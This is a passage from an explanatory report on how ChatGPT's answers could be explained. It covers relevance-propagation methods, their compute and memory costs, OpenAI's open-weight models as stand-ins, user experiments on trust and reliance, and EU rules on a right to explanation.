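| Standing instructions | 1,500 | 0.1 |
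| Search results | 6,480 | 1.5 |
| Reasoning | 2,000 | 0.6 |
| User's question | 20 | −0.2 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2.0 |

A heatmap of the question alone would leave out everything that favoured the answer. If the software also rescaled the colours, the user's words could look decisive. OpenAI could fix much of this problem without publishing the hidden text, by showing each part's total relevance and naming the highest-scoring web page. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) suggests treating high-scoring sources as citations, which would help users check an answer that draws on a long document.

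Reasoning is harder to handle because the model generates it and then uses it as input. LRP treats each reasoning token like a word of the prompt. Some relevance still reaches the prompt, because the vectors at the reasoning tokens' positions contain information from it, but the rest stops at the reasoning tokens. To find out why the model wrote those tokens, an analyst has to run further backward passes starting from them.

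*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does this kind of tracing for models that also take images. It builds a table of how much each token contributed directly to each later one, then uses the table to account for indirect contributions. In a simple version, if "Ice" supplied 0.1 of an answer directly and 0.5 of a reasoning step that supplied 0.8 of the answer, its total share would be 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Multiplying shares assumes that they combine simply, which may not hold over a long chain of steps.

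Tracing 2,000 reasoning tokens one at a time would also take a lot of computation. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) argues for analysing reasoning by sentence instead. It finds that a few sentences, typically those where the model makes a plan or goes back on an earlier step, have an outsized influence on what follows. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) also divides reasoning into units, and scores each one by its estimated effect on the probability of later ones. The number of forward passes grows in proportion to the number of units. In tests on five datasets and four reasoning models, removing units in order of these scores changed the models' behaviour more predictably than using scores from alternative methods.

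According to OpenAI's model card for its gpt-oss models, developers using the models' chat format should remove the reasoning behind earlier answers before the next turn. An explanation of a later answer in a conversation therefore has to use the text the model received for that answer, not the complete transcript.

### Rules for new designs

Many large models, including Mixtral, use a mixture of experts, which replaces the feed-forward block in each layer with several parallel networks called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts. In gpt-oss-120b, the router picks the four highest-scoring experts out of 128 in each layer. The model then turns their scores into weights with the softmax function and adds up their weighted outputs.

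CP-LRP treats these weights as constants, while AttnLRP passes half the relevance of each product back through the router. To find out which rules accounted for AttnLRP's large lead on Mixtral, its inventors began with CP-LRP and replaced the rules one type at a time:

| Rules | Top token in the answer |
|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 50% |
| AttnLRP for attention | 70% |
| AttnLRP for attention and products in the experts | 78% |
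| AttnLRP for the router as well | 96% |

The router rule added 18 percentage points, so OpenAI could not safely ignore routing if ChatGPT's models use it. Even this rule covers only the experts that the router selected. A word may have mattered because it moved one expert into the top four and pushed another out, but LRP can't assign relevance to the output that the excluded expert would have produced.

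Smaller changes in design can also affect the scores. The learned number *b* in gpt-oss lets an attention head attend to nothing. In the earlier example of a head, the two tokens had values of 1 and 5 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and AttnLRP gave the first token's attention score a relevance of −0.444. If *b* takes half the attention, the weights fall to 0.4 and 0.1 and the output to 0.9. The softmax rule then gives

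1.386 × (0.2 − 0.4 × 0.45) = 0.028

The sign has changed because the token's value of 1 is now above the head's output instead of below it. Software that rescaled the weights to add up to 1 would get this wrong.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, software designed to avoid the need for new rules for every model design. It works with basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, rather than components such as attention heads. Deep-learning programs already record these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP follows the graph backwards and applies a rule to each operation. It has rules for 47 operations, and a new model that uses only those needs no code of its own.

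The graph often lacks numbers that LRP needs. To divide the relevance of 3 + 1 = 4, for example, the software has to know the 3 and the 1. Gradients don't require them, because raising either number by 0.1 always raises the sum by 0.1, so the graph doesn't store them. DynamicLRP handles this as follows:

1. It leaves a placeholder, called a promise, at the addition and continues backwards.
2. It finds an earlier value that the graph did store, such as a 0.5 that the model had doubled to get the 1.
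3. It repeats the doubling to recover the 1, and recovers the 3 in the same way.
4. It divides the relevance and passes the shares back along the operations it has already visited.

Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 models for language, images and sound, including some that are not transformers. DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92 per cent) in their graphs. This shows that the software can process the models, but not that its scores are faithful. For instance, the paper's suggested rule for addition ignores the signs of the two numbers, which Bach and colleagues had warned against.

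The faithfulness tests were nevertheless encouraging. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's score of 1.46 for the area between the deletion curves. It processed 9.7 images a second against AttnLRP's 6.0, but used 1.6 gigabytes of memory against 0.96. On questions about a text, the token it scored highest was in the correct answer 94 per cent of the time for one language model and 95 per cent for another. But Lee and Millan Arias had to choose suitable rules and settings by hand to match AttnLRP on images, so DynamicLRP automates more of the programming than of these choices. None of the 15 models was a mixture of experts, and the largest had about 1 billion weights, so it is unknown whether DynamicLRP would work on a model of ChatGPT's size.

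### What an explanation would cost

Take the 10,000-token input above and an answer of 300 tokens. One forward pass over all 10,300 tokens gives the logits of the whole answer, because the answer already exists and the model only has to read it. LRP also needs the values from every layer for its backward pass. To save memory, the software can keep only some of them and recalculate the rest, which requires a second forward pass. If a backward pass costs as much as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb, the totals are:

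| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, one heatmap for the whole answer | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| LRP, one for each of 15 sentences | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| LRP, one for each answer token | 600 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Leave-one-out, every input token | 10,001 | 0 | 10,001 |

Leave-one-out takes about 2,500 times as much compute as LRP to produce a single heatmap. It takes only about eight times as much to produce a heatmap for each of the 300 answer tokens, because each leave-one-out pass shows how removing one input token affects all of them at once. With the same input and an answer of more than about 2,500 tokens, leave-one-out would take less compute than LRP to produce a heatmap for every answer token.

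Perturbation takes much less compute if the analyst removes whole sentences. ContextCite, described in *SelfCite* (2025), removes random sets of sentences from the context and fits a simple formula to the resulting probabilities of the original answer, much as LIME does. It typically needs 32 to 256 forward passes. This is close to the compute LRP needs for 15 sentences, but ContextCite scores only sentences and relies on most of them being unimportant.

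*Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influences through conversations with several turns, compared ContextCite with scores based on attention. ContextCite needed 64 forward passes, while the attention-based scores needed one. On a benchmark of conversations in which models use tools, ContextCite was better at recovering the links between turns for only two of four models, and only modestly (55.3 to 52.3 and 54.0 to 50.0).

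OpenAI's computers processed each of the 10,300 tokens about once to generate the answer. By this rough count, a single LRP heatmap would take about four times as much computation as generating the answer. That is too much to do for every reply, but OpenAI could easily do it for users who press a button to request an explanation.

Memory could be a bigger problem. The AttnLRP paper tested Llama 2 with 70 billion weights on four processors with a total of 160 gigabytes of memory. Perturbation worked with the model's maximum of 4,096 tokens, but LRP ran out of memory, even though the software recalculated some values instead of storing them. At two bytes per weight, the model alone would fill 140 gigabytes, so the failure partly reflects the small machine. Memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers according to the paper's table, but logarithmically according to its text.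 The square root fits the usual way of recalculating values, which takes two forward passes.

Attention increases the memory LRP requires because LRP needs the attention weights, which fast modern software avoids storing. With 10,300 tokens, each head in gpt-oss-120b has about 53 million weights in a layer where it can attend to the whole text. At two bytes each, the weights for the 64 heads in one such layer take up 6.8 gigabytes, and those for all 18 such layers take up 122 gigabytes. Recalculating one layer at a time would reduce that to 6.8 gigabytes. "AttnLRP: Attention-Aware Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers" suggests writing special programs for graphics processors to save more memory, and calls for research on how quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits, affects relevance.

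Outsiders who use leave-one-out on a hosted model have to pay for every query. Removing each of 10,000 prompt tokens in turn means sending about 100 million tokens, which would cost $100 at an illustrative price of $1 per million, not counting the replies. They also can't apply ContextCite directly to OpenAI's newest reasoning models, because it needs the probability of the original answer, which OpenAI doesn't provide for those models.

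### OpenAI's open-weight models as stand-ins

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes. These were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, as Fortune (2025) reported, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped that they would enable new kinds of research. The model card gives these details:

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
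| Weights in use for each token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Memory needed to run it | One 80 GB processor | 16 GB |

Both gpt-oss models write out their reasoning in full, so researchers can include it in an explanation. They use the same system and developer roles as the models in OpenAI's API, which makes them useful for studying hidden instructions. They can search the web and run Python code if a developer connects them to those tools. To save memory, OpenAI stores the experts' weights at 4.25 bits each, so anyone who applies LRP to these models faces the unanswered question about quantization.

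In October 2025, OpenAI followed up with two versions trained to label content according to a written policy, described in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). These versions suit research on content moderation better than research on a general chatbot. OpenAI also offers a model with 0.4 billion weights from its work on sparse circuits. The company's list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes no newer open-weight model.

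Researchers have begun to analyse attention in gpt-oss. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports attention sinks at the first token of the smaller model. It also notes that the learned number *b* has no value vector, so a head can use *b* to reduce its output but not to add a constant piece of information, as it could with an ordinary token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of the same design in a different model, where the learned sink took most of the surplus attention in some heads but the first token remained the main sink in others. Anyone who draws a heatmap for gpt-oss should therefore still check whether the first word is highlighted because of its position.

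No published study appears to have applied LRP to gpt-oss. One reason may be a lack of software support. Lee and Millan Arias's list of the designs that LXT supported when they wrote includes Llama, Qwen and GPT-2, but not gpt-oss. Someone would have to write and test LRP rules for gpt-oss's router, learned sinks and unusual activation function.

Such a study could show whether LRP is faithful on a model that OpenAI built, and how relevance divides between instructions, search results and reasoning. It could not explain a particular ChatGPT answer. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those behind its o3 model, and the larger version scored close to o4-mini on several benchmarks, but similar training and scores don't imply the same internal computation. ChatGPT has since switched to GPT-6. LRP's accuracy on gpt-oss may also differ from its accuracy on ChatGPT, since the ranking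 of AttnLRP and CP-LRP reversed between GPT-2 and Llama 3.

Researchers can still use a stand-in model to make predictions and test them on ChatGPT. They could compute relevance for a few hundred prompts on gpt-oss, then delete the highest-ranked words from the same prompts in ChatGPT and, for comparison, delete random words. If deleting the highest-ranked words changed ChatGPT's answers more, the heatmaps would be useful for choosing which perturbations to try. But the result might only mean that both models need the same words to do the task, as any competent reader would.

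### Explanations from OpenAI or access for researchers

OpenAI could supply heatmaps itself. They would come from the model that gave the answer and reflect its hidden input, and users would need no technical skill. OpenAI's main obstacle would probably be commercial secrecy.

The main objection to OpenAI producing these heatmaps itself is that users would have to trust the company being examined. OpenAI would choose the method, the token to explain and the text to leave out, and a flattering choice would be hard to detect. Users could test some heatmaps by deleting the highlighted words and asking again, but they couldn't delete hidden instructions to test a claim about them. OpenAI could make its heatmaps more credible by publishing the method and its results on deletion tests, including tests on wrong answers.

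Independent researchers could check much more if OpenAI let them run approved programs on its computers. They would not need a copy of the model weights. A program could compute relevance inside the company's systems and return only the scores and the results of deleting the top-ranked words. This would take up OpenAI staff time and create some security risk, since a badly designed program could leak weights or private conversations. OpenAI would also decide which researchers got access and might want to approve what they published, so it would need to agree in advance that they could report unfavourable results.

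Companies already give selected outsiders early use of their models. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, and that a US executive order set up a voluntary scheme that lets the government have advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. These arrangements are about national security, and early use does not by itself give access to a model's internals. In July 2026, OpenAI announced free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models for 100,000 academic researchers. That will allow many perturbation experiments, but LRP would require much deeper access for a much smaller group.

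## Do explanations give users well-founded confidence?

The reviews that recommended explaining ChatGPT expected explanations to build users' trust. That expectation combines three claims: people who see an explanation feel more confident, understand the system better, and rely on it more appropriately. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Each claim can be true without the others, and experiments give the least support to the one about appropriate reliance.

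An invented example shows how confidence can rise while decisions get worse. A user judges 100 answers from ChatGPT, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 56 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Good decisions | 56 + 18 = 74 | 63 + 6 = 69 |
| User's average confidence | 65% | 85% |

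With explanations, the user feels much more confident but makes five more mistakes. Researchers who asked only about trust would call the explanations a success. The result also depends on how accurate ChatGPT is. If it had been right 95 times out of 100 and the user had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, good decisions would have risen from 79 to about 87.

### How people respond to ChatGPT's own explanations

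Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran two studies for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In June 2024, sixteen people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT to answer three questions each: one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one in mathematics. They could send as many messages as they liked.

ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 tasks and wrong in 13, and in one task it gave no answer at first. The participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.97 when they agreed with a right answer and 6.15 when they agreed with a wrong one.

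The participants then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or telling it that it was wrong. Only 3 of the 47 repeated tasks ended with a different answer, but confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, but it suggests that asking for more explanation changes people's confidence more often than their answers. Nine of the 16 participants also thought that ChatGPT's replies described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Some thought so because it worked through a problem in steps, others because it cited sources.

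In August 2024, Kim and colleagues followed this up with a controlled experiment on 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, using replies from a fictitious assistant, "Theta". The researchers had prepared these replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, and they made Theta right exactly half the time. Some replies included an explanation, meaning supporting details for the answer, and some included three links to sources. The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta:

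| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points, but also with wrong answers by almost 5. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Without explanations or sources, the wrong answers were more convincing than the right ones, probably because the questions were so difficult.

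Participants could hardly tell a good explanation from a bad one. When there were no sources, they rated how well the explanation justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made them less inclined to ask follow-up questions, which might have exposed errors. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 65 per cent wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28 per cent when Theta explained it.

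Overall, participants answered 44.5 per cent of the questions correctly with bare answers, 47.7 per cent with explanations, 52.6 per cent with sources and 51.5 per cent with both. The assistant they used was wrong half the time, which is much worse than ChatGPT on most factual questions. If people responded the same way to one that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would score about 63 per cent with bare answers, 72 per cent with explanations, 69 per cent with sources and 74 per cent with both. Explanations would then clearly be worth having, but mainly because they make people accept more answers, which helps when nearly all the answers are right. Accepting more answers would not protect anyone from the 10 per cent that are wrong.

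Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that revealed the error. One, for instance, stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 70 per cent of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations and 83 per cent of those that had consistent ones. Since the contradictions occurred in only three questions, something else about those questions may account for part of the difference. A fluent model whose explanations contain fewer contradictions would also give users fewer such warnings.

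Showing a model's written reasoning seems to carry a similar risk. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such text as human-like thought, describes an experiment by Palod and colleagues in which participants could not check the model's answers. Seeing the reasoning, or a summary of it, made them more likely to trust the model whether or not it was right. ChatGPT shows its users summaries of its reasoning.

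### Experiments with heatmaps

The explanations in these experiments were text written by a model. An LRP heatmap is more likely to be faithful to the model's computation, but it may still not help people.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this on 180 people with no background in computer vision, deep learning or language processing. The model was VGG-16, an image classifier, and its task was to recognise birds in photographs. Akula and Zhu randomly divided the participants into nine groups. All of them first looked at pictures with the model's predictions, and eight groups also saw one type of explanation each. The participants then had to judge which images the model would get right. The researchers calculated two percentages:

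justified positive trust = share of the model's right answers that the person expected to be right

justified negative trust = share of the model's wrong answers that the person expected to be wrong

The measure of reliance is proportional to the sum of two scores. Someone who trusted the model blindly would score 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second, so the scores measure understanding more than a feeling of trust.

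None of the five groups that had seen heatmaps, including one shown LRP heatmaps, did significantly better than the group without explanations. People did better with counterfactual explanations or explanations based on concepts, such as stripes. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of LRP at 1.6, counterfactuals at 7.2 and concepts at 7.4. In a further test, the heatmaps did not help participants recognise which of three image classifiers were more reliable.

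With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Despite the paper's title, it also provides little evidence about attention in ChatGPT. Akula and Zhu call all five heatmaps "attention based", but VGG-16 has no attention heads, so none of the heatmaps showed attention weights. They chose images because they considered heatmaps more faithful for images than Jain and Wallace had found attention to be for text. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to a chat system. But a heatmap shows only which parts of the input mattered, not how the model used them. That is one likely reason for the result, and it applies to prompts as well as images.

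A bad heatmap may be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments with 1,150 people who tried to predict the decisions of image classifiers. Some saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of each picture but contained no information about the classifier. They predicted its decisions less accurately than people who saw no explanation. An attention map that highlights the first word of every prompt could mislead people in the same way.

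There is less evidence for text. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024), participants guessed how a classifier would label a text, with or without attributions. The attributions changed their accuracy by at least 12.9 per cent, but their confidence did not change to match, so people may not notice whether an explanation is helping them. In *CafGa* (2025), participants chose the most helpful of three attributions of a language model's output, one created by another participant and two by software. Their choices can't show whether any of the attributions was better than having none.

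No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown chatbot users LRP scores or token heatmaps and measured whether this helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run on an open-weight model. It would need plenty of wrong answers and three groups of users: one shown AttnLRP heatmaps, one shown no heatmaps, and one shown random colours, in case any colourful display makes an answer look more credible.

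People might get more out of heatmaps if they could ask questions about them. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 participants. One group discussed heatmaps and similar explanations of image classifiers with a specially trained chatbot, a second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third read written material. The first group reported understanding the explanations better and trusting them more, and they were better at using them to choose the best of several classifiers. Their understanding did improve, but this took a conversation, and the result may differ for explanations of long texts.

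### Putting a model's internals into words

Two projects from 2026 looked for explanations that ordinary people can use more easily. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) judges explanations by their usefulness to people as well as by their faithfulness and plausibility. One of the thesis's methods turns attributions into sentences. Software finds pairs of passages whose agreement or conflict affected the model's certainty, and the model then describes these passages.

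The thesis includes an experiment that put these explanations to the test, by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people to judge eight claims from fact-checking websites. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, had labelled each claim true or false and given a percentage for its certainty. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents on which the model had based its verdict. One group read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, a second read an explanation of its verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage. The groups used the model's verdicts as follows:

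| Group | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty explained | 71% | 32% |
| Verdict explained | 76% | 39% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the explanations did not affect confidence or trust either. Participants still rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, which suggests that an explanation can seem helpful without improving decisions.

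Unlike in the experiment with Theta, explanations did not noticeably increase reliance on wrong answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that this was because people could check them against the documents. Participants said they had used the documents in 68 per cent of their decisions, more than any other information. People without an explanation were more likely to open every document (83 per cent, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the other groups), so explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. Because everyone had access to the documents, the experiment can't show how much they improved decisions.

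*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adapts two research techniques for people with no formal background in AI. Its website shows a grid with a row for each token of a prompt and a column for each layer of an open-weight model. The first technique, the logit lens, fills each cell with the token that the model would favour if it had to answer at that point. The second lets users drag a cell from one prompt to another, which copies the model's internal vector across. In one demonstration, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but answers "Paris" after someone drags in a vector from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. This shows that the vector carried enough information to change the answer.

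The researchers compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how a transformer works. Of the 61 participants, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used the guide. The main results were:

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test, out of 13 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental effort, median out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

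PatchLens users found the work less demanding and experimented far more than Transformer Explainer users, but they scored lower on the knowledge test. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 2.8 points in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.3 in favour of PatchLens. PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher despite their lower scores, although the difference in ratings could be due to chance. The researchers gave no knowledge test beforehand, so they couldn't measure how much anyone had learned. They also did not test whether participants used chatbots more sensibly afterwards.

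Looking inside a model can also make people less confident. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to 13 philosophy graduate students. The students who had been most confident at the start became less sure that they could explain how language models produce text. The researchers saw this as a correction of earlier overconfidence.

Knowing how a model works may not be enough to change how people use it. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru, in which a short lesson on ChatGPT's mechanism and limits did not stop people from following its wrong recommendations and made them ignore right ones more often. After a two-hour workshop studied by Clerc and colleagues in 2026, however, students judged a model's responses more accurately. Practice at checking answers may help more than knowing how the model works.

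### Sources and stated uncertainty

Someone who only wants to check an answer needs a source more than an account of how the model produced it. If ChatGPT has already searched the web, showing a link takes almost no extra work.

The main problem with sources is that people rarely open them. In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When participants did click, they took about twice as long over a question (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1) and were right more often. If Theta was wrong, they found the right answer 37 per cent of the time after clicking and 24 per cent without clicking. More careful people may click more, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Warren and colleagues got far more people to read the evidence, perhaps because it was on the same screen.

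Sources can also create unfounded confidence. The links in the experiment with Theta led to real pages that were mostly accurate, which isn't true of every link a chatbot provides. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which summarises earlier controlled studies, citations can increase trust even if they support the answer only weakly. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), naming sources increased trust more than anything else the researchers tried, but only for factual or technical questions. Participants' trust did not always match the quality of the answers.

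More detailed evidence can make people warier without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers and shows the evidence for each claim separately. In a test with 26 people, participants trusted the language model less with this system than with a simpler interface, but they relied on the model about as much and were about as confident. Time pressure may partly explain this, since several participants hardly edited the model's text.

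In *Find By Idea*, Martens (2025) showed people texts from a model's training data that resembled their question. Their trust appropriately fell when two of the texts gave conflicting answers. Outsiders can't do the same for ChatGPT because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data.

Stated uncertainty requires even less effort from users than a source does, because they can take it in at a glance. It also influenced participants in the fact-checking experiment, who used 63 per cent of the verdicts given with high certainty and 47 per cent of those given with low certainty. However, the researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones, so the stated certainty could not help participants decide which verdicts to use.

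Such a number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the answers marked "80 per cent certain" are right. With calibrated numbers, a user could accept the answers marked 95 per cent and look up those marked 60 per cent. ChatGPT's stated confidence in the medical tests of GPT-3.5-Turbo was almost the same for right and wrong answers, so it would not have helped users decide which answers to look up. OpenAI could check calibration by comparing stated certainty with results on questions whose answers are known, which is much easier than checking whether a heatmap is faithful.

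A third aid, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the model's. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that this may reduce overreliance but takes more effort. It makes little sense for someone who asks ChatGPT because they have no idea of the answer, but it could suit a doctor who wants a second opinion.

### Finding errors and contesting decisions

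Explanations can do some things that sources and stated uncertainty can't. Neither of those would have pointed Tan and colleagues to the word "commas" in the instruction that a small model failed to follow. Developers looking for the cause of an error don't need an attribution to be reassuring. They can test it on many examples and discard it if it doesn't hold up.

People also need explanations to contest decisions about them. Suppose a company uses a language model to rank job applications and rejects someone with a two-year gap in employment. The applicant can't look up whether the gap mattered, but a perturbation test could check whether the ranking changes when the gap is removed. If it does, the applicant can explain that the gap was for parental leave or argue that the company should ignore it. The explanation has to be faithful, because otherwise the applicant would be arguing against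 a reason that didn't affect the decision.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for an explanation when software makes a decision about them without real human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as a refusal of credit. The organisation responsible for the data must then provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". In many such cases, the person can also demand human intervention and contest the decision.

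The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this duty in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. It suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. This kind of counterfactual explanation doesn't require access to a model's weights.

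The EU's AI Act, whose rules take effect in stages, adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems, including many of those for hiring, education and credit scoring. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation, which the Act calls the deployer, must then explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not prescribe attributions or any other technique. Providers of high-risk systems must also design them so that deployers can interpret the output, and so that the people overseeing the systems can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on that output.

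Neither law gives someone who asks ChatGPT about polar bears a right to know how it produced the answer. As the provider of a general-purpose model, OpenAI has to document its models for regulators and for companies that build on them, but this duty doesn't include explaining individual replies. If an employer used ChatGPT to reject job applicants, the duty to explain those decisions would fall mainly on the employer, which can't see the model's attention weights or compute relevance scores. The employer could still record the prompt, the model version and the reply, and test how changing details of the application affects the result.
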